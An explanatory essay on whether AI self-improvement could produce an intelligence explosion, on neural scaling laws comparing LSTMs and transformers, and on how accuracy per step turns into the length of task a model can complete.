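A different reply to worries about complexity is that an AI could become more capable without any change to its software. Loosemore and Goertzel made this argument in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), seven months before Allen and Greaves's essay. They were defending the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 idea that a machine smarter than any human could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion".

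The futurist Anders Sandberg had listed software complexity among the things that might slow an intelligence explosion. Loosemore and Goertzel answered that an AI that found its own software too complicated to improve could develop faster hardware instead. They note that neurons exchange signals only about once a millisecond, so electronics could be much faster. With a thousandfold speed-up, a human-level AI could do a thousand years of thinking in a year without any increase in the size of its design.

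Speed can only partly substitute for better software. Loosemore and Goertzel suggest that AI scientists running 1,000 times as fast as people could go from school physics to relativity in a day. A day at that speed equals less than three years of human thinking, and Einstein took about ten. Some experiments also can't be hurried because they depend on slow physical processes, such as the growth of a silicon crystal. Loosemore and Goertzel reply that clever researchers might find quicker experiments, and that laboratories complain about a shortage of good scientists, not about how long physical processes take.

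The argument also starts from an AI that can already do research as well as people can. Loosemore and Goertzel explicitly leave open whether software complexity might prevent anyone from building the first such AI. Allen and Greaves were mainly arguing about that question, so both essays could have been right.

### Naam's model of design difficulty

The science fiction writer Ramez Naam gave the worry about complexity a mathematical form in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, published in early 2014. He argues against a "hard takeoff", in which each AI designs a smarter one in less time than the last one took. He says that for most interesting problems, the work needed to solve them grows much faster than their size. In chemistry, even the fastest approximate methods for simulating molecules need computation proportional to the square of the problem's size.

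Naam asked what would happen if designing a mind were similar, with the effort required growing as the square of the mind's intelligence. In the original version of his essay, he concluded that an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself, so successive AIs would become less intelligent.

This is a mistake. Give the team an intelligence of 1 and its AI an intelligence of 2. The AI took 2² = 4 units of effort to design. If the effort a designer can supply in one round is proportional to its intelligence, the AI can supply 8 units, which is enough for a successor with an intelligence of √8, or about 2.83. In general:

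next intelligence = 2 × √(designer's intelligence)

The successive AIs have intelligences of 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on, approaching 4. Each is more intelligent than the last, but by a shrinking margin: the second is 41% more intelligent than the first, and the third is 19% more intelligent than the second. The 70% figure comes from dividing by √2 when the model requires multiplying by it.

The original answer also fails a simple check. The team had already designed a mind of intelligence 2, so a more intelligent designer with the same time should manage at least that. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* points out that an AI could also match its own intelligence by copying itself. Naam's updated essay gives the correct figures of about 40% and 19%, and says that the AI's intelligence would at most double overall.

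Naam still concludes that there is no takeoff unless the difficulty of design is linear or very close to it. The same calculation for other powers shows how much depends on "very close":

| Effort to design intelligence I | First AI | Second | Third | Fourth | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | none |
| I<sup>1.1</sup> | 2 | 3.76 | 6.66 | 11.2 | 2,048 |
| I<sup>1.5</sup> | 2 | 3.17 | 4.32 | 5.31 | 8 |
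| I² | 2 | 2.83 | 3.36 | 3.67 | 4 |
| I³ | 2 | 2.52 | 2.72 | 2.79 | 2.83 |

With a power of 1.1, the limit is about 2,000 times the intelligence of the original team. Even the limit of 4 could matter a great deal, since it means four times the ability of everyone who worked on the first AI. Gwern notes that the arguments of Good and Vernor Vinge, the writer who popularised the singularity, don't require intelligence to grow forever, only to exceed the human level by enough that people lose control of events.

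### Where the limit comes from

The limit in Naam's model depends on an assumption separate from the difficulty of design, which is that every AI gets the same amount of time and has to design its successor from scratch. Gwern objects to holding resources fixed, because an AI could use more computers or take longer.

Suppose instead that each AI can build on its predecessors' work. The first AI represents 4 units of effort. It adds 8 more, for a total of 12, which gives its successor an intelligence of √12, or 3.46. That successor adds 13.9 units, which brings the total to 25.9 and intelligence to 5.09. The next reaches 6.80. The gain per round approaches 2, so intelligence grows steadily and without limit even though difficulty still grows as the square of intelligence. This assumption seems more realistic, because programmers rarely throw away a working system before improving it.

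Steady growth is not an explosion, because each doubling takes about twice as long as the one before. If effort were proportional to intelligence, doublings would come at regular intervals, and if effort grew as a power of intelligence below 1, they would come faster and faster.

Later work asks the same question in more measurable terms. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* quotes Tom Davidson's version, which measures software by how much 2020-era computation one of today's operations can replace. If the returns to software research are above a certain threshold, each doubling of software efficiency comes sooner than the last, even with fixed hardware; below it, each doubling takes longer and progress gradually dies down. Davidson expects returns to worsen eventually in either case. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also allows for a middle case, in which self-improvement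 multiplies the speed of progress but doesn't keep accelerating it.

Naam cites the chipmaker Intel as a real-world example. Intel uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then help design the next generation. Yet the time for computing power to double has stayed roughly constant, which shows that a feedback loop doesn't have to accelerate. However, better chips didn't make Intel's engineers smarter, so most of the intelligence in the process stayed outside the loop. An AI that designs AIs would improve the designer as well as its tools.

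Naam's chemistry example has weakened too. He mentions protein folding as a problem that remained hard despite decades of growth in computing power. Gwern points to AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, which learned from known structures instead of simulating the physics exactly. Exact simulation is as hard as ever, but biologists no longer need it for many purposes.

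### Felten's logarithm

The computer scientist Ed Felten proposed an even more pessimistic rule in a 2018 post for CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy. Chess programs' Elo ratings had risen in nearly a straight line for over 30 years, while computing power and algorithmic efficiency had both grown exponentially. Felten suggested that designing intelligent machines might work the same way, so that exponential growth in a machine's intelligence brings only linear growth in its ability to design others.

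In Felten's model, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. A designer 1,000 times as intelligent as one with an intelligence of 10 would make progress only four times as fast, because the logarithm of 10,000 is four times that of 10. Over a long time T, intelligence grows roughly as T × log T, which is only slightly faster than linear growth. He concludes that Good was not justified in calling an intelligence explosion unquestionable.

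The chess evidence is weaker than it looks, because the same programs' Bradley–Terry strength grew exponentially over those decades. Felten calls Elo the natural measure of chess skill, but we can't tell from chess whether a machine designer's output behaves like an Elo rating or like Bradley–Terry strength. Applying his rule would require measuring the intelligence of designers and their designs on the same scale, which chess ratings can't provide. Felten says we can't know whether machine design is like chess, though he finds such diminishing returns very plausible.

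### Why hard problems may not hold AI back

Gwern objects more broadly that computational complexity theory deals with exact solutions to the worst cases, and practical work rarely needs either. For example, people have found the shortest possible route through a set of 85,900 cities, and a route through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.05% of the shortest. A search for useful AI designs could have similar shortcuts. The possibility of shortcuts was also the main weakness in Squark's conjecture about searching for intelligent programs.

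The theory also ignores constant factors. Two programs can face the same steep rise in difficulty while one runs a thousand times as fast as the other. If the work grows as the square of a problem's size, the faster program can handle problems about 32 times as large in the same time. If the work doubles with every extra unit of size, it can handle problems only about 10 units larger. This objection is therefore strong against Naam's quadratic model but much weaker against exponential difficulty, which Naam also thought possible.

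Copying AI systems could matter even where individual systems improve slowly. A champion Go player needs 15 years or more of training, while copying a trained AlphaZero takes only as long as transferring its files. Gwern argues that millions of human-level AIs could change the world even if none of them solved a problem that people can't.

Small advantages can also have large effects. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak Elo rating of about 2,882 with the 3,358 of Komodo, a leading chess engine in 2016. Ignoring draws, Komodo would beat Carlsen in about 94% of single games but 99.8% of five-game matches, because the player who wins more games takes the whole prize. In work where output adds up, such as translating documents, being 1% better is worth about 1% more, however long the work continues.

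## Language models: how LSTMs and transformers improve with size

The builders of language models keep the design short and enlarge the trained system, instead of enlarging the design by hand as Cyc's builders did. They can predict fairly accurately how much each enlargement will reduce the system's error, using formulas called neural scaling laws.

A better architecture can lower the error at a given size, but researchers disagree about whether it also changes the exponents in these formulas. If it does, its advantage grows as models get larger, and a test on small models can badly underestimate it.

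### The scaling law for one architecture

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a long text. A loss of 2.3 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 1 in 10. For a single architecture, the loss follows this formula quite closely:

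L = E + A / N<sup>α</sup> + B / D<sup>β</sup>

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and text, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will say next. The other two terms make up the reducible loss. One falls as the model grows and the other as the training text grows.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula to over 400 transformers, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They used the results to plan a model called Chinchilla, and the formula is now usually called the Chinchilla law. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph, and found that the 2022 numbers were slightly wrong.

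| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | 1.69 | 406 | 0.34 | 411 | 0.28 |
| Corrected, 2024 | 1.82 | 482 | 0.35 | 2,085 | 0.37 |

The original fitting program averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, which gave a value so small that the program stopped before it reached the best fit. The published margins of error were a sign of trouble because they were far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The original fit also put the best use of compute at about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected fit gives about 20, in line with the 20 that Hoffmann's team had used to train Chinchilla.

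With an exponent of 0.34, ten times the parameters divides the parameter term by 10<sup>0.34</sup>, or about 2.2. The table below applies the corrected law to a model of nanochat's size, with 20 tokens per parameter, and then to larger versions. (Nanochat's real loss would differ, because it learned from other text.)

| Parameters | Tokens | Parameter term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
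| 561 million | 11.2 billion | 0.44 | 0.44 | 2.69 |
| 5.61 billion | 11.2 billion | 0.20 | 0.44 | 2.45 |
| 5.61 billion | 112 billion | 0.20 | 0.19 | 2.20 |

Enlarging only the model soon stops helping much, because the data term stays at 0.44. Enlarging both the model and the dataset tenfold takes 100 times the compute and divides the reducible loss by about 2.3. The reducible loss is therefore proportional to compute raised to the power of about −0.18, so halving it takes about 50 times the compute.

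The model in the first row typically gives the right token a 1 in 15 chance, and the model in the last row gives it a 1 in 9 chance. The floor corresponds to about 1 in 6. These gains are small for so much compute, but loss has no fixed relation to usefulness, and a benchmark score can jump suddenly while loss falls smoothly.

### Why published exponents differ so much

Some studies fit a power law to the whole loss without subtracting the floor, which makes the exponent look much smaller. In the example above, the whole loss falls only from 2.69 to 2.20, so a power law fitted to those two numbers would have a compute exponent of about 0.04 instead of 0.18. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, warn that leaving out the floor can easily understate an exponent by more than half. Ord's figure of 1/20, from OpenAI's 2020 results, also describes the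 whole loss.

The formula itself is only approximate. It assumes that extra parameters reduce the loss by the same amount however much text the model learns from. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this on 404 existing training runs and found that extra parameters help more when there is more text. They propose adding the parameter and data terms as before, but then raising the sum to a power k:

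L = E + (A / N<sup>α</sup> + B / D<sup>β</sup>)<sup>k</sup>

This formula is the Chinchilla law when k is 1. When k is below 1, a large data term makes the loss less sensitive to the number of parameters, which matches the observations.

They fitted both formulas to part of the data and used them to predict the rest. For models trained on more text than any in the fit, the average error fell from 1.98% to 0.88% of the loss. For models beyond the fitted range in both parameters and text, it fell from 5.17% to 0.70% among their own 134 training runs, but only from 2.46% to 2.31% among the existing runs.

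Errors of a few per cent can lead to very different advice. According to Videau and colleagues, the two formulas' recommended numbers of tokens per parameter differ by a factor of about 100 for the largest models. The exponents also mean different things in the two formulas. With unlimited text, the reducible loss in the newer one falls as N to the power α × k, so an α of 0.7 with a k of 0.25 gives an exponent of 0.175, which describes slower progress than Chinchilla's 0.35.

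### How an LSTM and a transformer read text

The LSTM, short for "long short-term memory", was a leading design for language models before the transformer appeared in 2017. It reads a text one token at a time and keeps a memory of fixed size, which is a list of numbers. For each token, it does the following:

1. It combines the new token with what it has in memory.
2. It uses learned controls called gates to decide how much of each number in memory to erase and how much new information to add.
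3. It uses another gate to choose which parts of the memory to use in predicting the next token.

A transformer keeps a separate entry for every token it has read. To predict the next token, it draws mainly on the most relevant entries through attention, which works like recall in an associative memory. Each layer applies attention and then processes the result further.

Suppose a story mentions that Ann left her keys in a drawer, and 300 words later she opens the drawer and takes out her ___. An LSTM can fill in "keys" only if its memory still holds that information after hundreds of rounds of erasing and adding, while a transformer can go straight back to the entry for "keys".

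An LSTM does the same amount of work for each token however long the text is, but a transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work that attention takes. However, a transformer can process all the tokens of a training passage at once, while an ordinary LSTM has to process them in order, which makes poor use of modern chips.

### Measuring one architecture against another

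A compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a new method reduces the computation needed to reach the same performance. If an LSTM needs 10<sup>19</sup> operations to reach a given loss and a transformer needs 10<sup>18</sup>, the transformer's gain is 10.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how this gain changes with scale in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which they have since revised. They trained transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with about 1.6 to 20.5 million, using the same web text and the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). They tuned the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the parameters, separately for each architecture across 11 sizes. They then took the lowest loss each architecture reached at each level of compute, subtracted a floor of 1.9, and fitted a power law to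 the rest.

The transformer's gain over the LSTM was 7.9 at a reducible loss of 3.4 and 29 at a reducible loss of 2.5. Extending the fitted lines to the amount of compute that notable models used in 2017 gives a gain of about 77. This figure was about 91 in the earlier version of the paper, according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*.

Most other improvements barely changed the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues built an old-fashioned transformer by undoing four changes made since 2017, such as a newer way of encoding each token's position in the text. Its exponent was 0.089, almost the same as the modern version's 0.093. Switching between two common training methods, Adam and SGD, also made little difference.

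### Why the gap grows

Suppose the reducible loss is a / C<sup>x</sup> for the old design and b / C<sup>y</sup> for the new one, where C is compute. An old model with compute C then matches a new model with a smaller amount of compute, C′, when

a / C<sup>x</sup> = b / C′<sup>y</sup>

Solving for C′ gives

C′ = (b/a)<sup>1/y</sup> × C<sup>x/y</sup>

The compute-equivalent gain, C / C′, equals a constant times C<sup>1 − x/y</sup>. If x and y are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If y, the new design's exponent, is larger, the gain grows without limit as long as both power laws hold.

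Gundlach and colleagues measured exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. The gain therefore grows as the LSTM's compute to the power 1 − 0.067/0.093, or about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in that compute multiplies the gain by 1.9. This agrees with the two gains above. An LSTM needs about 100 times as much compute to lower its reducible loss from 3.4 to 2.5, which multiplies the gain by 100<sup>0.28</sup>, or 3.6, and takes it from 7.9 to about 29.

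An unusual way to measure a transformer's progress is by the compute an LSTM would need to match it. Given the same exponents, that amount grows superlinearly, as the transformer's own compute to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. Doubling a transformer's compute therefore has the same effect as multiplying an LSTM's by 2.6. But it reduces the transformer's reducible loss by only about 6%, so the superlinear growth mostly reflects how slowly LSTMs improve.

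The lines cross at around 10<sup>13</sup> operations when extended toward less compute, far below the range of the experiments. If the power laws held there, the LSTM would have been the better design for anyone with less compute than that. Developers who test new ideas only on small models could therefore miss an important one.

The benefit of an improvement can also depend on scale without the improvement changing an exponent. Epoch AI's *how fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory that attention needs. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models that had plenty of memory, so its benefits weren't obvious until models became much larger.

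### What the 88% figure covers

Gundlach and colleagues also estimated that, at the compute of notable models in 2023 (about 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations), all the improvements they studied together gave a roughly 3,360-fold gain over an LSTM. They attributed 88% of this gain to two changes whose value depends on scale. They calculated the shares from logarithms because separate gains multiply.

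| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the log gain |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of parameters and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6 | 12% |

The better balance came from the Chinchilla work. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had advised developers to use most additional compute for more parameters. Under their rule, a developer with 100 times the compute would train a model about 29 times as large on only about 3.5 times as much text. Hoffmann's team recommended increasing both about tenfold. The older rule becomes less efficient relative to the newer one as compute grows. The gain of 3.7 in the table depends on developers having followed the older rule and then the newer one, which is unclear for many models.

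The other changes helped less in combination than their individual gains would suggest. In the small-scale experiments, multiplying the individual gains gives a combined gain of 21.7 over the LSTM, but the measured gain was 7.9.

The gain over LSTMs can keep growing even if no one invents a better method. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a transformer with a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of its parameters for each token, has a gain of about 2 over an ordinary transformer at every scale. Measured against an LSTM, the same design's gain keeps rising with more training compute. Any estimate of progress in algorithms therefore depends on which old method it uses for comparison.

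### How far the result can stretch

The models in these experiments were tiny. Even nanochat has 19 times as many parameters as the largest one. At 40 tokens per parameter, training the largest transformer took roughly 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations, so the 2023 estimate extends the fitted lines over a further 65,000-fold increase in compute.

Small errors in the exponents greatly change the estimated gain over that range. When Gundlach and colleagues kept the measured loss at 10<sup>16</sup> operations and changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

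The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because developers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, while there is little published work on scaling LSTMs. Training settings can matter a lot. Removing dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, cut one small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap or even change the exponents.

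Two other differences could have affected the LSTM's exponent. Its training traced each error back through at most 32 tokens, while the transformer could use all 128 tokens of a passage. If larger models benefit more from distant words, this limit would hold back the larger LSTMs most. The LSTMs also had a single layer at every size, while the transformers gained layers as they grew. However, the two-layer LSTMs that the researchers tried had a higher loss and a lower exponent.

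### The case for fixed exponents

The strongest evidence that architecture hardly affects the exponent comes from xLSTM, a modernised LSTM. Like the original LSTM, it has a fixed-size memory, but it can process a whole training passage in parallel, and it alternates its memory layers with the kind of processing layers that transformers use. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared it with transformers in 672 training runs, using models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters and up to 2 trillion training tokens.

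With 22 tokens per parameter, the compute exponent was 0.047 for xLSTM and 0.050 for the transformer. With 110 tokens per parameter, the exponents were 0.046 and 0.047. Beck and colleagues didn't subtract a loss floor when fitting these exponents, which makes them small and could hide a modest difference between the architectures. But xLSTM had the lower loss at every level of compute they tested, so a model without attention can match transformers over this range.

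The best xLSTM and the best transformer for a given amount of compute also fell close to a single line relating loss to the number of parameters. xLSTM did better because its memory step takes less compute than attention, which left enough for a larger model. The advantage is in the coefficient of the scaling law, and it was greater for longer passages.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, offer a theory of why exponents might be fixed. They divide a transformer's reducible loss into three parts, which are due to limited training, limited width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token) and limited depth (the number of layers).

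Softmax is the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. As a model becomes more certain of its predictions, softmax shrinks the correction from each training step, and the theory predicts that the part of the loss that depends on training time falls as a power law with exponent 1/3. In normal training, more time also means more text, so the exponent for data is 1/3 as well.

A model also represents many more concepts than its width allows it to keep fully separate, so the concepts interfere with each other. Doubling the width halves the error from this interference. Doubling the depth halves the rest of the error, because the layers make similar corrections whose errors partly average out.

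The exponent for size follows from counting parameters. The number of parameters is roughly proportional to the width squared times the depth, so doubling both multiplies it by eight. The errors from width and depth both halve, which gives an exponent of 1/3. If developers increase parameters and text by the same factor, each grows as the square root of compute. The reducible loss then falls as compute to the power −1/6, so halving it takes 64 times the compute.

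The corrected Chinchilla exponents of 0.35 and 0.37 are close to 1/3, and Liu and Gore found training-time exponents of 0.31 to 0.37 in four models from the Pythia family. They describe the Pythia evidence on width and depth as less conclusive. All the models they fitted were transformers, so the fits can't show that LSTMs follow the same law.

### Exponents from the statistics of language

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, trace the exponent for data to the text itself. Their theory uses two properties of a text:

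- The statistical connection between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n<sup>−β</sup>.
- Each extra token of context makes the next one easier to predict, but by less and less. The uncertainty that more context could still remove falls roughly as n<sup>−γ</sup>.

This β is different from the one in the Chinchilla law. A model that learns from P tokens can only detect connections stronger than the random noise, which is about 1/√P. It can therefore use context up to a distance of about P<sup>1/(2β)</sup>. Substituting this distance into the formula for uncertainty gives a reducible loss that falls in proportion to P<sup>−γ/(2β)</sup>.

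For example, if β were 1, a model would need 100 times as much text to make use of 10 times as much context. With a γ of 0.325, the value measured for a collection of simple children's stories, that increase in text would cut the reducible loss by about half.

The formula has no adjustable numbers, and its predictions matched the exponents measured for two styles of transformer on two collections of text. But the theory assumes that a model quickly learns to use whatever context it can detect. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks, among other methods. A single-layer LSTM might be one of these exceptions, which would make the theory compatible with the lower exponent that Gundlach and colleagues found.

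One of the two theories attributes the exponents to the text, and the other to the way transformers learn and represent things. They also give different exponents for data. Liu and Gore's value is 1/3, while the value derived from the statistics of language is 0.14 to 0.19. Liu and Gore suggest that the lower values describe an early stage of training, before a model becomes confident in its predictions.

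Results on artificial data complicate both accounts. Barkeshli and colleagues trained small transformers to predict random walks on a network of about 8,000 points, where each step goes to a randomly chosen neighbour. Although nothing in this data follows a power law, the loss did, with exponents of about 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. When they trained transformers on increasingly simplified versions of real language, the exponent for parameters changed steadily while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5.

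So a scaling law doesn't require power laws in the data, and the same architecture can have very different exponents on different data. This doesn't refute Liu and Gore, whose argument requires the next token to be fairly predictable. In the random network it isn't, because each point has about 13 neighbours on average, all equally likely to come next.

The compute exponents below show how hard it is to compare results from separate studies.

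| Source | Architecture | Floor subtracted? | Compute exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Chinchilla fit | Transformer | Yes | 0.15 |
| Corrected Chinchilla fit | Transformer | Yes | 0.18 |
| Liu and Gore, theory | Transformer | Yes | 0.17 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Transformer | Yes | 0.093 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | LSTM | Yes | 0.067 |
| Beck and colleagues | Transformer | No | 0.047 to 0.050 |
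| Beck and colleagues | xLSTM | No | 0.046 to 0.047 |

Even among fits that subtract a floor, transformer exponents differ more between two studies than LSTM and transformer exponents differ within one. Gundlach and colleagues point out that Hoffmann's team used different text and a different tokenizer, and that another study using the same tokenizer as Gundlach's team found transformer exponents of 0.092 to 0.106. Only comparisons within a single study are therefore much use for judging architectures.

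### Where architecture does change the exponent

The clearest exception comes from chemistry. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained networks on 34 million examples to predict a molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms. Rotating a molecule doesn't change its energy, and the forces rotate with it. An ordinary network has to learn this rule from examples, but designers can build it into a network so that it always holds.

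As the networks included more of this symmetry, the exponent for parameters rose from 0.28 to 0.82 and the exponent for data rose from 0.31 to 0.75. Combining these as in the Chinchilla law gives compute exponents of about 0.15 and 0.39, so the compute-equivalent gain would grow as compute to the power 0.63. Each tenfold increase in compute would multiply the gain by about four, compared with 1.9 for transformers over LSTMs.

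Penalising an ordinary network during training for breaking the symmetry didn't bring the same benefit as building the symmetry in. Averaging an ordinary network's predictions over several rotated copies of a molecule improved the coefficient but not the exponent. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that developers shouldn't always leave a network to learn such basic structure by itself, even at large scales.

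This shows that exponents can depend on architecture, but there may be fewer suitable rules to build into a language model. The rotation rule is exact and applies to every molecule, while most regularities in language have exceptions. If an architecture built in a wrong or incomplete rule, its loss could level off at a higher value.

*Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) describes cases closer to language. In one study, convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position, improved faster with scale than transformers on an artificial language whose structure suited those filters. In another, a transformer that ran its middle layers twice improved faster with scale than one that didn't, but the two transformers also differed in width and other respects.

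Wang explains such differences with a simple model in which a task consists of many pieces of decreasing importance. The piece ranked j contributes an error of j<sup>−b</sup> until the system learns it, and a system with resources R has learned the first R<sup>ρ</sup> pieces. The remaining error then falls as 1/R<sup>ρ(b−1)</sup>. The task determines b, while the architecture and training method determine ρ. With b = 1.6, the exponent ρ(b−1) is 0.6 when ρ = 1 and 0.3 when ρ = 0.5.

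Two architectures therefore share an exponent if they learn the important pieces at the same rate, even if one is more efficient by a constant factor. This could be true of xLSTM and transformers but not of older LSTMs, so Beck and colleagues' findings don't necessarily conflict with those of Gundlach and colleagues.

### An experiment that could settle it

Wang proposes testing two architectures on two tasks, each suited to a different architecture. Researchers would first measure how quickly each architecture learns the structure of each task, without looking at the loss, and then use those measurements to predict the loss of larger models. If architecture affects exponents, a different architecture should have the steeper loss curve on each task. If exponents are fixed, the curves should differ only by constant factors on both tasks.

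The most direct way to test whether the exponents for LSTMs and transformers differ is to train larger LSTMs. The gain was 29 when the LSTM had used nearly 10<sup>18</sup> operations. If the exponents differ as measured, the gain should reach about 200 once the LSTM has 1,000 times as much compute. If the exponents are the same at larger scales, the gain should stay near 29. These predictions differ enough to be told apart despite some measurement error, and the LSTM would need only about 1% of the compute of the largest run in the xLSTM study.

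Researchers would need to use the same text, tokenizer and floor for both architectures, and tune both equally carefully at each size. When training the LSTM, they would also have to trace errors back over the full length of each passage. They could then change the old LSTM into an xLSTM one component at a time and see which change, if any, makes the curve steeper.

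## Long tasks: how accuracy per step becomes task length

A language model's loss falls slowly as the model grows, but a small drop in its error rate can let it complete much longer tasks. If one mistake ruins a task of 100 steps, a model that gets 99% of steps right finishes it 37% of the time, and one that gets 99.9% right finishes it 90% of the time. This is the strongest current argument that modest improvements to a model bring disproportionately large gains in capability.

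### The task-length formula

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the argument into a formula. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened on the other steps, and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of completing n steps is then p<sup>n</sup>. Setting this equal to 0.5 gives the length of task that it completes half the time:

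n = ln 0.5 / ln p

If each step succeeds independently with probability p and any error fails the task, the system has a 50% chance of completing a task of ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. This is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. When p is close to 1, ln(p) is almost exactly minus the error rate, so the length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate.

Progress can therefore look slow when measured by accuracy per step but fast when measured by task length. For the length to double repeatedly from one step to 16, accuracy has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and then 96%, a smaller gain each time. Sinha and colleagues suggest that length may be the better guide to economic value, since employers often pay people for their time.

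### Length against size

The formula relates task length to accuracy per step but doesn't include model size. If the error rate falls in inverse proportion to size to the power 0.34, the exponent for parameters in the original Chinchilla fit, task length grows only in proportion to size to the power 0.34. Doubling the size would make the tasks the model can complete about 27% longer. The table shows how much larger a model would have to be than one with 99% accuracy per step, for three exponents.

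| Accuracy per step | Task length | Size, exponent 0.34 | Size, exponent 1 | Size, exponent 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| 99.9% | 693 | 870× | 10× | 4.6× |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 760,000× | 100× | 22× |

Length grows very steeply as accuracy approaches 100%, but it is superlinear in size only if errors fall faster than in proportion to size.

The exponent of 0.34 describes loss, and nobody knows how closely errors on a practical task follow the loss. Laber and colleagues' experiment on adding lists of numbers gives more direct evidence, because the length scale they measured is proportional to the length in this formula. Their exponent was 0.69, which is higher but still sublinear.

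Correcting mistakes could raise the exponent. A model that catches and repairs 90% of its errors can handle tasks ten times as long as one that repairs none. If larger models made fewer errors and also missed a smaller share of them, the two exponents would add. If each were 0.34, for example, length would grow as size to the power 0.68. Growth could be superlinear even if each exponent were below 1, as long as their sum were above 1.

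### Sudden jumps on all-or-nothing tests

The same arithmetic can make an ability seem to appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) collected many tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. On short arithmetic problems, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached about 13 billion parameters. The paper called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

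Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring method creates many of these jumps. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. Suppose also the error rate per token starts at 60% and falls in inverse proportion to model size raised to the power 0.34.

| Size | Accuracy per token | Ten-token answers fully right | Answer length right half the time |
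|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 40% | 0.01% | 0.8 |
| 10× | 73% | 4% | 2.2 |
| 100× | 87% | 26% | 5.2 |
| 1,000× | 94% | 55% | 12 |
| 10,000× | 97% | 77% | 26 |

The score for whole answers stays near zero and then climbs quickly, although neither the accuracy per token nor the length changes suddenly. The smallest model would probably score exactly zero on a test with 1,000 questions.

When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how close each answer was to the correct one, performance improved smoothly with size. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only when the model ranks the correct option first.

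Later work suggests that scoring isn't the whole explanation. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that performance on some tests stayed at chance until a model's training loss fell below a certain value, even with scoring that gave partial credit. The same year, Schaeffer and colleagues found that multiple-choice results are hard to predict because they depend on the probability a model gives to the wrong options as well as to the right one.

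An all-or-nothing score can also be the right one. A program with one broken line in ten may be worthless, so its user has good reason to care about the third column of the table. The 2023 argument shows that a sudden jump in usefulness needn't come from a sudden change inside the model, but the jump is just as important either way.

### How long models can follow a simple plan

Sinha and colleagues also tested how long models can reliably carry out a plan in practice, separately from whether they can make one. They gave each model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On every turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total.

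They tested four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and three Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time, but the best, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. For a model with a steady accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not fall to 50% until about turn 69.

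Larger models lasted considerably longer in both families. Sinha and colleagues saw no sign that the gains were diminishing, but declined to fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes from any one family. Those sizes span only an eightfold range, which is too narrow to show reliably whether the exponent is above or below 1.

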